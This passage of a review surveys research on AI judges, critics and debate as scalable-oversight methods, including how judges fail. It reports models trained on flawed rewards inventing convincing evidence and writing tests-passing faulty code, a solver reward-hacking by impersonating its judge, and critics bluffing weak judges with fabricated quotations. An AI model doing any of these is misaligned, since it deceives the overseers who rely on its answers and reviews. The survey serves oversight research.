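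*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) tested two models on questions about a passage of text that contained all the necessary information, so the models didn't have to rely on facts remembered from training. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers. The models answered more accurately than they judged on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

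These comparisons are harder to interpret than they look. As noted earlier, a model that accepts all its own answers has the same accuracy as a judge that it has as a solver. Its judging accuracy falls below its solving accuracy only if it rejects more correct answers than wrong ones. That can happen to a fairly good judge when most of the answers are correct. Take a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones:

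| Accuracy as a solver | Accuracy as a judge of its own answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| 70% | 84% | +14 points |
| 50% | 80% | +30 points |

The judge tells right answers from wrong ones equally well in every row, with a J of 0.6. So "judging is harder than solving" may mainly reflect how easy the questions were for the model. If the two models made more mistakes on MuSiQue than on the other benchmarks, that alone could explain why it was the exception.

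Bandyopadhyay also offers evidence that doesn't depend on this comparison. A language model's *attention* determines how much it draws on each part of its input. The models gave the passage only a fifth to a third as much attention when judging as when answering, and gave hardly any to the answer being judged. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but this suggests the models were not checking the answer against the passage very carefully. Training the models further on answering made them accept too many answers, and training them on judging made their own answers worse.

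### Judging one's own answers

A model that judges its own work is at a disadvantage, because whatever led it to a mistake may also stop it from seeing the mistake. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 models on nine tasks and compared how well judges assessed their own answers, answers from models in the same family (such as a Qwen3 model judging a smaller one), and answers from models in other families. The paper measures a judge's usefulness by *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This is how much accuracy would improve if one could resample without limit until the judge accepted an answer.

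The gain was smallest when models judged themselves and usually largest when they judged models from other families. Better solvers were no better at judging themselves. They accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, and slightly fewer of those from other families. This explains much of the disagreement between studies. Bandyopadhyay tested only self-judging, while Zhou and colleagues mostly paired models from different families and found that better solvers were generally better judges.

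The paper suggests that strong models have little to gain from checking their solutions again because they already check them while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has therefore usually checked its solutions once already and missed the errors that remain. Further training in reasoning made two families of Qwen models better at solving problems and at judging other families' solutions, but more likely to accept their own errors.

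Similarity between judge and solver seems to matter even when they come from different families. The paper compared the wording and content of the solutions that pairs of models gave to the same problems. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the judge accepted. Skill could explain part of this, since two strong models may write similar solutions and strong solvers' errors are harder to spot anyway. Still, the finding supports the simple precaution of choosing a judge from outside the solver's family.

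*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that were better at solving mathematical and factual questions preferred their own answers more often when judging. Some of this preference is justified, because a better solver's answer is more likely to be correct. To measure judging accuracy, the paper therefore uses only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct.

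### Tasks with a shortcut

Studies also differ in how much easier their tasks are to check than to solve. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, judges were most useful on Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. They helped less with questions about science, social science and everyday facts. Someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it by reading an answer that asserts it.

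Judges also helped less with matrix multiplication. According to the paper, this is because a matrix product has no shortcut like the one for Sudoku. Freivalds' test, described earlier, is such a shortcut for large matrices, but it doesn't help with very small ones. For three-by-three matrices, one round of the test takes about 27 multiplications, the same as computing the product again.

A judge also has to know the shortcut and use it. The paper's results therefore show how well these models check a product using their own methods. They might do much better if given instructions for Freivalds' test. The same could be true of other tasks that look hard to check.

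### What makes a judge more lenient

The judges in the experiment by Lin and colleagues were too lenient, but a judge can also be too strict. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (August 2026), Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked three models to find the first error, if any, in step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. On solutions that human annotators had found correct, two Qwen models reported an error about a fifth of the time, and Ministral-3-14B did so 69% of the time. The researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 82% of them to be simply wrong. In one, the model marked a multiplication as correct but reported an error in how the solution handled the units.

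The experiment tested whether a judge's earlier work changes its verdicts. In some inputs, the new solution followed a finished exchange in which the model had checked and then repaired a solution to a different problem. In others, it followed an equally long exchange about something else. The instructions for the new solution were the same in both cases. The false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower after the check and repair, and it was lower for all three models under all five wordings of the instructions.

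The models also missed slightly more real errors. For Ministral, in one version of the experiment, the false alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and the share of real errors detected fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. That looks like a change of threshold. The threshold changed significantly in 13 of the 15 combinations, while *d*′ did not change significantly in any. However, the test for *d*′ was only half as sensitive, and most of the estimates were in the direction of better discrimination, so a small improvement is possible.

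The shift made Ministral better for scoring solvers, because its J rose from 0.28 to 0.33. But it made Ministral slightly worse for filtering, because the ratio of TPR to FPR fell from about 10 to about 9, which means the answers it accepted were slightly less trustworthy.

The effect may not apply to all judges. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models because instructions to be strict or lenient hardly changed their false alarms. In one of them, the earlier exchange increased false alarms. When the Qwen models could reason at length before answering, their false alarm rate dropped to about 6% and the effect shrank to just over 1 point. Even so, an evaluator who uses one model to check a long series of answers should probably start a new conversation for each answer, or at least test whether doing so makes a difference.

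### Does it help to pool judges?

A majority vote of several AI judges can be more reliable than a single judge if their mistakes are independent. For example, if three such judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a majority vote would accept 97% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single judge.

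Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), relies on the optimistic version of this argument. Zhou and colleagues describe it as combining the verdicts of weak judges so that together they approach a strong one. In Iyengar's earlier results, voting reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers on science questions but not on mathematics questions.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested four AI judges that one might expect to make different mistakes. One was Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of possible answers and writes no explanation. The other three were ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. All four rated items such as learners' essays and chatbot replies against written criteria.

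Rao and Callison-Burch collected 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of ratings. The three language models judged the same items and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If their errors had been independent, given the criterion and the correct rating, the models would have repeated it about half the time. A panel that took the median rating was never significantly more accurate than its best member.

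However, the "correct" ratings are averages of human opinions. Of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. In some of these, the judges may have had a reasonable view that differed from the average, so the 96% probably overstates how often they share a real mistake. The judges also repeated Jev's errors on some items where the raters were unanimous, but there were only ten such items.

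Shared errors also limit the gain from sending difficult cases to a second judge. The experimenters simulated a system that kept Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and otherwise used one of the three language models. Even with the confidence threshold that worked best in hindsight, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. But on seven of the nine sets of ratings, a version that matched the best language model's accuracy cost less than half as much.

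Adding AI judges is useful to the extent that they make different mistakes, and judges from different companies or with different designs may still make the same ones. Before paying for a panel, an evaluator can test the judges on answers of known quality to measure how much their mistakes overlap.

### Training a model on a judge's verdicts

A judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model (the "student") tries answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earn a reward. Developers do this when there is no answer key, hoping the student will learn from the judge's knowledge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026) examined what the student learns.

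The experimenters trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned half a point. Each training run used 750 questions, and they then tested the trained model on new ones.

At its default threshold of 50% confidence, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, including many wrong ones. The students learned to answer nearly everything. After training with this judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. The specific mistakes that the judge had rewarded mostly did not carry over to other questions.

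Making the judge stricter caused a different problem. When Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, it rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, though it still answered questions about present-day capitals.

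The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, the set of questions that included the capitals. A right answer scores 100, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 50.

| Source of the rewards | Score on new questions | Known capitals of former states that the student no longer gives |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge | 84.2 | 0% |
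| Qwen judge, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

Those 12 training answers caused most of the loss. The experimenters copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12. When none of the 12 were rejected, Llama withheld 31% of the capitals it had previously named correctly. This rose to 85% with four rejected and 97% with all 12 rejected. The training hadn't erased the answers. When the experimenters prevented Llama from producing the words "I don't know", it got about 95% of the withheld capitals right.

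The student also became more extreme than its judge. Llama withheld most of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted, apparently because it had learned a rule about the whole category. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily miss this. With the judge set to accept as many answers as the answer key did, Llama still scored about as well overall as with the default threshold, but it already withheld 42% of the former capitals.

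Combining the verdicts of several judges didn't prevent the loss. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the students trained with this vote withheld 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

The good judges' knowledge had surprisingly little effect on new questions. Training with the answer key, with Sonnet, or with a judge that could see the reference answer corrected only about one more answer in 100 than training without outside knowledge. The students mainly learned to act on their own uncertainty. Yue and Vance therefore tried rewarding a student for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 attempts before training had agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when no answer had reached 20. Averaged over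 both students and three sets of questions, students trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and Llama withheld only 11% of the former capitals.

This method fails when a student is confidently wrong. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen's answers were right only about half the time even when 29 of 32 attempts agreed, and training it on its own majority answers scored 3.4 points lower than training it on the answer key. Raising the required agreement to 27 fixed this, but the developer needs some correctly labelled questions to find the right number. The experiments also cover only short factual answers and fairly small students. On one different task, the judges' mistaken rejections didn't cluster in particular categories, so it is unclear how often such clustering happens elsewhere. A developer can check for it beforehand by sorting the judge's rejections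 of known correct answers by type of question.

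## Experiments that give the judge a critic or a debate

AI judges working alone have to find a solver's mistakes. A *critic*, a model or person that looks for errors in an answer and reports them to the judge, could help, and so could an opponent in a debate. Experimenters usually compare these set-ups with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

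Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked unaided. The experiment didn't count good summaries wrongly rejected, so it doesn't show that people's verdicts improved. The researchers also measured the gap between how well a model could tell that an answer had a flaw and how well it could describe the flaw. Larger models did not clearly close this gap, so a model's yes-or-no verdict may contain information missing from its critique.

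Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about science-fiction stories that they could not read. Models that had read the story argued for a right or a wrong answer, and a program confirmed that their quotations were real. The judges chose between two answers, with these results:

| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
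|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When the experimenters selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and no opponent could quote the passage it left out. Zhang and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with people, many of the judges' errors in consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

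A judge who can't read the story benefits from quotations, so these gains may not carry over to judges who can see everything but lack skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). With AI judges, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But debate clearly helped more than letting the judge answer alone only when the judge lacked the source text.

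They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judges were then equally convinced whether its answer was right or wrong, so J was about zero. When the consultant had an opponent, the judges accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often.

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a model to give answers that people approve of, usually with an automated substitute for people's judgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers that a model gave before and after this training. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted.

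| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, model of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. When answering reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. When programming, they wrote faulty programs that passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer typically wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on those tests.

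The reviewers had only three minutes for a long passage and ten for a program, so more time might have helped. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### One critique of an answer the judge can see

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal returned to judges who can see the whole problem and the whole answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out an abstract rule and produce the right grid.

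In the consultancy condition, a solver wrote an answer and then argued for it. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which read the answer, declared whether it agreed, and argued for that view. A weaker model then accepted or rejected the answer. Five solver–judge pairs gave these results:

| Solver and critic (share of problems solved) | Judge (share of problems solved) | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
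|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. When the judge received simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points because the judge's score under consultancy went up. About 7 points is therefore the safer estimate for this pair.

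In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points while its false rejection rate stayed roughly the same, so J rose by about the same amount as false acceptances fell. When a solver defends its own answer, the judge becomes more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right. A critic can give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

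Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help, one of which is that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the problem and the answer. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. Models were better at checking answers than at solving problems in all five pairs, so that advantage alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

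The other condition is that the judge must check the criticism instead of merely summarising it. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had verified the answer for itself:

| Judge | Verified under consultancy | Verified in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
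| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

For the last two judges, a critic seems to have replaced some of the judge's own checking. The explanation is plausible, but five pairs can't establish it. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the data can't separate their effects. There are ten ways to pick three pairs out of five, so an irrelevant property shared by three of them would match the results by chance one time in ten. The three successes also involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge the small number of pairs and the difficulty of separating their conditions from general ability.

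In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which complicates the case for debate. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would also score in that range. The transcripts suggest that the judges did check, but someone who trusted the critic could skip the judge and get about the same accuracy. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, and the experiment didn't include critics instructed to mislead.

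Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the answer and that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. So one independent critique seems to be enough for grading a batch of answers, and it takes less work than a debate.

### People who start out with the wrong answer

A human judge may bring mistaken beliefs to a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants held a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus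 4.5, and chose again.

The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group that questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant but smaller than it looks. Someone who abandoned their first answer and guessed at random would be right half the time, so doubt about a mistaken answer could alone account for more than half of the rise. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, so the final score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way and may not be above chance. A separate group read debates and then discussed them with others. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, but the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the discussion itself contributed nothing to it.

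Combining people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers pooled individual choices into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Among people who had read debates, 61% of all final choices were correct, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant, and it did no better with a consultant. None of three small open models improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

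But most of these judges started with much higher scores than the human participants, so they had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. When the experimenters instructed half the AI judges to hold a false belief, which lowered starting scores to about 50%, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 still didn't improve significantly. Starting scores therefore account for part of the difference between people and AI judges, but probably not all of it.

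### Letting the two sides agree

A debate requires both sides to keep defending their answers, even if one side realises its answer is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, presented in July 2026), two models that had given different answers to a question instead looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer after each exchange. A much weaker judge read the discussion and gave a final answer.

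The test set contained 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Averaged over three benchmarks, two pairs of models and two weak judges, the judges scored as follows:

| Help for the judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Cooperative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

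Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points on average. One of the two models was always right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. Debate did little or no better than that, so the judges learned essentially nothing from it about which side to believe. Always taking the answer of the generally stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, better than the cooperative method.

Cooperation's advantage over debate also depended on the strength of the judge, which Jiang and colleagues examined for one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation did 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse than debate with the two stronger groups. This doesn't show that the stronger judges did worse with cooperation than they would have done unaided.

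A likely explanation is that the judge hardly takes part in the cooperative version. The two models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both models settled on a wrong answer, which the paper calls an "agreement trap", the judge almost never rejected it. Cooperation can therefore give the judge better answers while leaving its J on those answers close to zero. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models sincerely try to find the truth, and a judge that accepts nearly every shared answer offers little protection if they don't.

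### Whether the results conflict

These three studies used "debate" for quite different set-ups, and they measured its benefit against different baselines.

| Study | Who argues | What the judge decides | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | A solver, and a critic that may agree or disagree | Whether one visible answer is correct | The solver argues alone |
| Carro and colleagues | Two copies of one model with assigned sides | Which of two statements is true | The judge's own earlier choice |
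| Jiang and colleagues | Two different models that disagree | The answer to a multiple-choice question | A debate with fixed positions |

The most important difference is probably that a critic is free to agree with the answer. If a strong critic objects only when it believes an answer is wrong, the objection itself is evidence. When the experimenter assigns the sides, someone objects to every answer, so the judge has to rely entirely on the arguments. This is harder and may be why weak judges did no better than chance in the debates that Jiang and colleagues ran. So their finding that debate worked badly for weak judges doesn't contradict the gains from a single critique.

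Results for small AI judges conflict more directly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and climate. Consultancy produced larger gains than debate when the consultant was right but large losses when it was wrong. Debate gave steadier results, and Qwen sometimes did better with it than unaided. Carro and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, in debates with assigned sides, and found no significant gain. The topics could explain the difference, since a small model was probably trained on far more text about Covid than about obscure technologies, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

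### Training a solver and a critic against the judge

The comparisons so far used answers from models that weren't trained to persuade the particular judge grading them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead trained a solver based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques and earned a reward when the judge rejected the answer. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

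Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, which is called *reward hacking*. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the answer key.

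Accuracy staying near its peak matters more than the two-point improvement, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

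Letting the solver reply to the critique made no difference with the ordinary judge, which agrees with the finding that one critique is enough. The reply helped when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic often bluffed this weaker judge, for instance by inventing quotations from the solver's answer, so the reply may have helped by exposing false accusations. A single critique may be enough only if the critic hasn't been trained to persuade and so hasn't learned what a weak judge will believe.

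A related experiment suggests that a well-informed critic isn't enough. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a model to classify answers, and it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded the model for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. This fits the condition that the judge must be able to use the criticism.

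### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

If a critic invents an error in a wrong answer and the judge believes it, the judge reaches the correct verdict. That would count as a success in the experiments above, although the same tactic would also lead the judge to reject a right answer. To detect invented errors, researchers need to know which errors an answer contains.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, presented at the AAAI conference, provide that information for five groups of long solutions. These cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixed set that includes the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked or described the error in each flawed solution. The researchers asked models whether a solution was correct and, if it was flawed, what was wrong with it. The best score on each task was:

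| Dataset | Verdict (F1) | Flawed items whose error the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | 0.87 | 87% |
| Meta Python650 (arguments about whether a program is correct) | 0.97 | 77% |

The two columns use different measures, so the difference between them isn't the share of verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. For example, a model that accepts a flawed solution also fails to identify its error. Comparing models is more informative than comparing columns. On the science questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at identifying the errors, which an evaluator who looked only at verdicts would have missed.

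Some failures may reflect disagreement about where an error begins. When o3 received the correct solution to a science question along with the flawed one, its account of the first error matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time. Another language model judged whether the descriptions matched, which adds some uncertainty.

In a more direct test using the programming data, Recchia and colleagues selected arguments that gave the right verdict on a program but misidentified what was wrong with it. The best model found the fault in the argument 40% of the time, and human experts found it 26% of the time. The low human score suggests that the task is partly ambiguous, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, relying on a judge to screen critiques is risky, because a bad reason is easy to miss when the conclusion is right.

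A critic can also be right without being able to say why. In an earlier version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give the example of predicting the next word in a document. A model may pick the most likely word by combining many patterns that it can't put into an argument, and debate could then reward it for choosing a word that is easier to defend. The gap that Saunders and colleagues found between detecting flaws and describing them raises the same concern. If a critic detects a real flaw but gives a bad reason, a judge that checks the reason may dismiss the warning, when copying the critic's verdict would have given the right answer. Asking the critic for a separate probability that the answer is wrong would at least preserve the warning.

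## Evaluations without an answer key

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which answers were right and hid this from the judge. They can't do that with a problem nobody has solved or a question that has no agreed answer. An evaluator could instead count an answer as correct until somebody shows an error in it, or could treat experts' preferences as gold labels.

### Correct until someone shows an error

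*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. Language models write questions, answer them and criticize each other's answers, and people judge only specific alleged errors.

One of the simpler questions in their experiment, written by GPT-3.5, is to find every polynomial with whole-number coefficients that has some power divisible by *x*<sup>2</sup> − 4. Suppose a solver's answer includes *x* − 2. A critic can reply that when *x* = −2, every multiple of *x*<sup>2</sup> − 4 equals 0, but (*x* − 2)<sup>*n*</sup> equals (−4)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is never 0. The judge can check this in a minute and reject the answer without knowing the right one.

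Every claim must come with a witness, which here means evidence that a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A critic can claim that:

- the answer is *incorrect*, because it contains a specific error;
- the answer is *obscure*, because missing or unexplained steps prevent the judge from checking it with reasonable effort; or
- the question is *ill-posed*, for instance because it has two readings with different answers.

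An answer is *critique-resilient* if no critic produces an incorrectness or obscurity claim that the judge upholds within a fixed budget of effort. The same answer could therefore pass with one set of critics and fail with a better one. The full procedure is:

1. A model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model may attack the question or the writer's answer. One upheld claim of any kind removes the question.
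3. Another model, the solver, answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
4. The question's writer accepts the solver's answer or files a claim against it.
5. The two models may debate the claim, for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote on it, and people decide if the vote isn't unanimous.
6. The solver wins if the writer accepted its answer or the claim failed, and loses if the claim succeeded. Unresolved cases don't count.

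Step 2 stops a model from winning by asking questions that nobody can answer, including itself.

A variant of the Bradley–Terry model turns the wins and losses into scores. The probability that solver *b* wins on question *i* by writer *a* is σ(β<sub>*b*</sub> − α<sub>*a*</sub> − δ<sub>*a*,*i*</sub>), where β is the solver's strength, α is the writer's strength and δ is how much harder the question is than that writer's usual ones. Nobody has to label the questions by difficulty beforehand. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the writer missed an error, and the recorded result is the same either way. α therefore combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at finding mistakes.

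Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model was to write one question per area, for a total of 352 questions and 2,464 pairings of a question with a solver. The models had up to five attempts to write a question that survived step 2. The four strongest models always succeeded, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 8 of the 44 areas. Removing the failed questions left 1,897 pairings. People with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on 186 disputed claims, or roughly half an hour per claim. Of these claims, 125 came from preliminary runs and failed attempts at writing questions.

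The solvers' scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three 2025 mathematics contests that have answer keys (AIME, BRUMO and HMMT). When models made the final rulings instead of people, even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mostly agreed with the human verdicts, and the resulting rankings had correlations of at least 0.98 with the original ranking.

### How much surviving criticism proves

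A ranking of these eight models could correlate this highly with the contests without separating models of similar ability. The scores fall into three tiers: four frontier models (DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro), then Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4 and GPT-4o, then GPT-3.5. If two rankings agree on these tiers and order the models within each tier at random, their expected correlation is 0.83. So the results show that the method can distinguish models of very different ability, but there is no good evidence yet that it can tell the best four apart.

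An answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. Solvers won 1,226 of the 1,897 pairings, and in 1,201 of those the question's writer accepted the answer, so no judge reviewed it. The false acceptance rate therefore depends mostly on how often one model, the writer, overlooks a mistake. The rules also let some known errors through, because if an answer is wrong but the critic identifies the wrong error, the claim fails and the solver wins. This discourages invented accusations, which were hard to detect in the debate experiments, but it also means that more wrong answers are accepted.

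Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. They suggest that the method misses fewer errors as models improve, which may be right. But two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, and AI judges share many mistakes, so the contradictions give only a lower bound on the number of wrong answers that survived.

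Omissions are another problem, because a witness usually points to something in the answer. The obscurity claim helps, since a critic can point to where a proof skips a step. But the critic has to notice the gap, and someone who doesn't know that a crucial study exists can't object that a literature review leaves it out. The obscurity rule also counts some correct answers as failures because they are too terse to check.

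The success of the weak judges is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. When the panel of models was unanimous, it upheld 566 claims against solvers' answers and rejected 10, so a judge that upheld every claim would have agreed with the panel in 98% of these cases. People judged the claims on which the panel disagreed, which were probably harder. But the judges also saw the debate, in which a solver could admit its mistake, and the rules treat an admission as confirming the claim. None of this tests a weak judge against a critic that has learned to make false accusations persuasive, like the one Kenton and colleagues trained. The stability of the ranking is even weaker evidence, because people decided only 61 claims in the main run, and replacing their verdicts could hardly have changed a ranking based on 1,897 outcomes.

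Marro and colleagues designed the method for problems that people can no longer check, but the questions in this experiment were not that hard. Claude's sample question asks for the singular points and the genus of a given curve, a textbook exercise for a specialist. That made it possible to test the method. Researchers can later run better critics on the old questions and revise the scores, whereas a conventional benchmark usually needs new questions once models have mastered it.

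### Expert preferences as gold labels

A research proposal can be a poor use of time even if it contains no identifiable error. In such cases, evaluators often rely on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

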